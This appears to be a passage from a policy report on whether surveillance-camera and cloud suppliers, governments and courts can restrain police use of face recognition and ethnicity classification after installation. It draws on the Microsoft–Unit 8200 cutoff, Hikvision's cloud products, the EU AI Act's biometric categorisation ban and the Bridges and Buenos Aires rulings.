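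A Chinese firm could most easily show that its checks are real by refusing sales to foreign police, because this need not offend Beijing. A refusal might still cause offence where the Chinese government promotes the sale, as it did in Nepal. Elsewhere, Hikvision, Dahua or Uniview could publish a list of the police orders they have turned down and the reasons, but none of them appears to have done so.

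## Control after the system is installed

A supplier that has delivered a camera system can still stop updating it, end software licences, shut off cloud services, refuse repairs or demand to see how the police use it. A government can order companies in its jurisdiction to do most of these things, and the operator's own government can restrict the operator by law. A supplier's influence depends on how much outside support the system still needs, and a network that runs on the police's own servers needs very little.

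### Updates, licences, repairs and inspections

A camera stores its firmware in its own memory, so it keeps working when updates stop. The owner loses new functions and security fixes, but can reduce the security risk by disconnecting the cameras from the internet. The owner can also run newer analysis software from another developer on a server connected to the cameras.

Since December 2025, the United States has barred changes, including many software updates, to approved devices on the FCC's Covered List inside its own borders. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) exempts foreign-made drones and routers until at least January 2029, but doesn't mention cameras. The FCC reasoned that blocking security patches could itself put users at risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made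 drones and routers*. A July 2026 FCC draft proposed making such exemptions permanent for covered equipment that already had approval.

A supplier would need an update to delete an ethnicity function from installed cameras, as Hikvision says it did. But police who control their own cameras can usually decline to install the update, and a government that bans all updates would also block the deletion.

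A supplier can keep more control by requiring the software to renew its licence with the supplier's server every month or year. If the supplier refuses a renewal, the software stops working. If the buyer has paid for a permanent licence that the software checks on the buyer's own machine, the supplier can't turn it off remotely. St Petersburg bought licences for its ethnicity classifier, and the type of licence would determine whether the developer could still disable it.

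The buyer may also find a replacement, as Chinese police did when the reseller Landasoft copied IBM's software.

Refusing to maintain a system weakens it only slowly. In an April 2026 letter to partners about the FCC's plans, Hikvision (2026) wrote that existing equipment could stay in use, but that import limits could affect replacement parts, warranty service and technical support. If a tenth of a city's working cameras failed each year and the police couldn't replace any, about 59% (0.9⁵) would still work after five years. In practice, the police would buy spares through a distributor or fit another brand, since many cameras and recorders follow common connection standards.

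Inspection is the only one of these measures that could let a supplier find out whether the police are targeting a minority. The inspector would need to see who is on the watchlist and why, what officers searched for, and which alerts they followed up. On a locally run system, the police hold all those records and can delete them, so a contractual right to inspect is of little use unless the supplier can also withhold something the police need.

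### Hikvision's cloud products

Cloud services create the strongest technical dependence, because part of the system runs on another company's computers. Two of Hikvision's cloud products rely on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division. Hik-Connect links cameras and recorders to a phone app, and HikCentral Connect lets a customer manage many sites through a browser or an app without buying servers. Amazon could withdraw its service from Hikvision, which would affect customers in many countries at once. Hikvision could also close a single police force's account.

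Hikvision's product brochure *HikCentral Connect* describes what runs in the cloud and what stays on site. If the cloud service ended without a replacement, the functions would divide roughly as follows.

| Function | After a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Watching live or recorded video from elsewhere through the app | Stops |
| Alarm notices and video clips sent to phones | Stops |
| Searching for people by their attributes across several sites | Stops on the cloud platform |
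| Video archived on Amazon's servers | Out of reach unless the customer has a copy |
| Remote door opening and remote maintenance through the platform | Stops |
| Recording to a local recorder or a memory card | Continues |
| Viewing and playback on the local network | Continues |
| Matching against a list stored in the device | Continues |

Hikvision built its products to keep working when they lose their connection. According to Hikvision, cameras on its cloud storage plan save video locally during a network failure and upload it once the connection returns. Hikvision's *How to Solve Hik-Connect Offline Issue* (2019) directs owners whose device appears offline in the app to the device's own menu, which still works.

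Watchlists can also be stored on the device, as on the Yanqi school's face terminals. In Nepal, Damak Municipality's *Technical Compliance Sheet* specifies a vehicle camera with a block list of up to 50,000 records, which suggests that the camera does the matching itself.

The Nepali government tender template that the Associated Press found requires cameras to be compatible with Hik-Connect but doesn't require them to connect to it. Kathmandu's police control room could probably keep watching and recording if Amazon withdrew. A small police post that watches its cameras only through the phone app would lose much more.

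More expensive equipment may depend less on the cloud. IPVM's *Hikvision 'Phone Home' Raises Security Fears*, an older test, found that many Hikvision devices contacted Amazon's servers by default. The cheaper models supported the cloud service, but the high-end ones did not. Hikvision's product range has changed since then, so this is weak evidence about what police use today.

Installed systems may be growing more dependent on cloud software. In September 2026, Hikvision (2026) announced Hik-Connect 7, which adds an AI engine called HIKO to the cloud software. If more of the analysis moves from the camera to the cloud, withdrawing that software would disable more of the system.

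If Amazon withdrew, Hikvision could rent servers from other companies, including Chinese cloud providers that Washington has little power over. The devices in IPVM's test looked for an internet address under hik-connect.com, a domain that Hikvision controls, so it could point many of them to new servers without anyone visiting the cameras. Moving the stored video and rebuilding the software would take longer, but Amazon's withdrawal would probably disrupt the service for months rather than end it.

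Amazon's sales to Hikvision and Dahua probably need no export licence, so Amazon can decide whether to continue them. The company told the Associated Press that it adheres to ethical codes of conduct, complies with US law and doesn't itself offer surveillance infrastructure. Amazon rents out general-purpose servers, but it has also advertised to Chinese companies expanding abroad, including at a policing expo in 2023, so it should expect some of its customers to sell to police.

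Hikvision told the agency that it conducts due diligence to prevent abuse, and that it would "categorically reject any suggestion" of involvement or complicity in repression. Dahua also said it conducts due diligence. Hikvision has less of an excuse for not knowing who uses its equipment when they are cloud customers, because the service requires accounts and subscriptions, and the company could at least find out which police forces have them.

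### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A cloud company can cut off a security agency, as Microsoft did in 2025 with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications. The people under surveillance were Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, but the case concerned stored phone calls, not cameras or software that classifies people by ethnicity.

The unit depended on Microsoft because it had so much data. In 2022 it began storing the calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, after concluding that it lacked the infrastructure "to bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls", as Lawfare recounts. The archive in a Dutch data centre reached up to 8,000 terabytes, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*.

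The Guardian and two Israeli outlets revealed the arrangement on 6 August 2025. Microsoft announced a review nine days later, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its investigators read Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the reporting.

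Smith said the journalists had sources that Microsoft couldn't use because of its privacy commitments. A cloud company that won't look at its customers' data can see how much storage they use, but it may need a leak to learn what the storage is for. Storage use would reveal even less about camera systems, because a watchlist of one minority takes up no more space than a watchlist of burglars.

Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* reports that the unit appears to have moved its archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the Guardian's questions about this at the time. The unit had 50 days between the article's publication and the end of Microsoft's services to save its archive, and nothing in Smith's statement suggests that Microsoft tried to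 freeze or delete it.

Unit 8200 lost access to Microsoft's large-scale processing and AI analysis tools, and moving to another provider would take time, according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025). But Microsoft remained a key supplier to the rest of the Israeli military. In a letter published with Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend further business that contributes to abuses.

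Most police camera networks would be easier to bring home than this archive. A camera that records at 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day. A thousand such cameras, with footage kept for 30 days, need

1,000 × 30 × 43 GB ≈ 1,300 terabytes

which fits on about 65 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, before backups. A city that can pay for a thousand cameras can pay for those.

A buyer can also use the contract to try to prevent a supplier from cutting off access later. Israel's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021, forbids the companies to suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service, according to leaked documents described in *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). A company that suspended access would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials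 had anticipated pressure on the companies from employees, shareholders and activists. Google replied that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Amazon said it respects customers' privacy and has no "visibility into their workloads".

Such a clause protects the buyer if the supplier has moral objections to providing a service, but not necessarily if the supplier's government prohibits it. If Congress did so, an American company would have to weigh penalties under the contract against breaking the law at home.

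### The European ban on sorting people by race

A law in the buyer's own country can restrict a system that needs nothing from abroad. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to "deduce or infer their race", political opinions, religious beliefs and certain other traits (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*).

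The EU ban on systems designed to infer individuals' race covers marketing a system, putting it into service and using it, so it applies to the seller as well as the police. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the separate ban on live face recognition by police in public places applies only to use. A company can therefore sell live face recognition in the EU, but not a camera designed to infer each passer-by's race.

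Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the law and the European Commission's guidelines, shows how much depends on definitions:

- **Skin colour.** A system that sorts people by skin or eye colour falls outside the ban. Dahua could argue that its "skin color analytics" do only that. But an authority could reasonably conclude that "yellow", one of its values, is a racial category and not a colour anybody's skin actually is.
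- **Groups.** Analysis of a whole group that doesn't single anyone out is also outside. Officials in St Petersburg, who have called their classifier a statistical tool, might try this argument if the city were in the EU. It could fail if the software labels each face before counting.
- **Ethnicity.** Article 5(1)(g) mentions race but not ethnic origin. The EU's data protection law for police fills some of this gap, because it bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds that include ethnic origin.

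The police exception is the hardest part to interpret. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A court that read the second phrase on its own could allow police to sort almost any faces by race. The guidelines treat the phrase more narrowly, as part of the exception for lawfully acquired datasets. Their examples include labelling features such as age, scars or tattoos in child abuse images to identify victims, and filtering images by distinctive tattoos to find suspects.

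Even on the narrow reading, police might save street footage and later filter it by features that correlate closely with ethnicity. Whether that is legal would depend on how they acquired the footage and on data protection law.

Using a watchlist made up of one minority's members would also fall outside the categorisation ban, because it doesn't involve inferring anyone's race. The other ban would cover live matching by police, but not later searches of recorded video. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* notes that this ban has narrow exceptions.

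Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the compliance software company Modulos. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a police force may face less pressure than the company that supplied it. It is unclear whether any authority has yet used the categorisation ban against a camera system.

### Two court cases

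Courts elsewhere have stopped police face recognition under older laws. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that the force had used live face recognition unlawfully. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also done too little to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that the police still had a duty to check for bias.

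South Wales Police paused its deployments after the ruling, then resumed them with new policies and an independent test of the software.

In April 2022, a judge in Buenos Aires suspended a street surveillance system used to find fugitives. Officials had made millions of requests to the national identity registry for people's biometric data, although the list of fugitives had only tens of thousands of names. That September, a second judge ruled the system unconstitutional because the city had started it without the oversight its own law required. The court could examine records of how the system had been used, which a camera manufacturer without access to the police's servers could not have done.

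Neither lawsuit was about a system aimed at one ethnic group, and neither ruling showed that police stopped profiling a minority. Microsoft's withdrawal didn't show this either, since the unit kept its archive. To show that profiling had stopped, a researcher would need to know who was on the watchlist and whom officers stopped, both before and after the order, and whether officers went back to picking people out by eye.

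Legal control also requires someone who can safely bring a case and a court that can make the police obey. Ed Bridges, who sued the police in Wales, was a British citizen supported by a human rights group. Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no comparable way to challenge the police. A Tibetan in Kathmandu without a refugee card would have to sue police who could question him about his missing papers.
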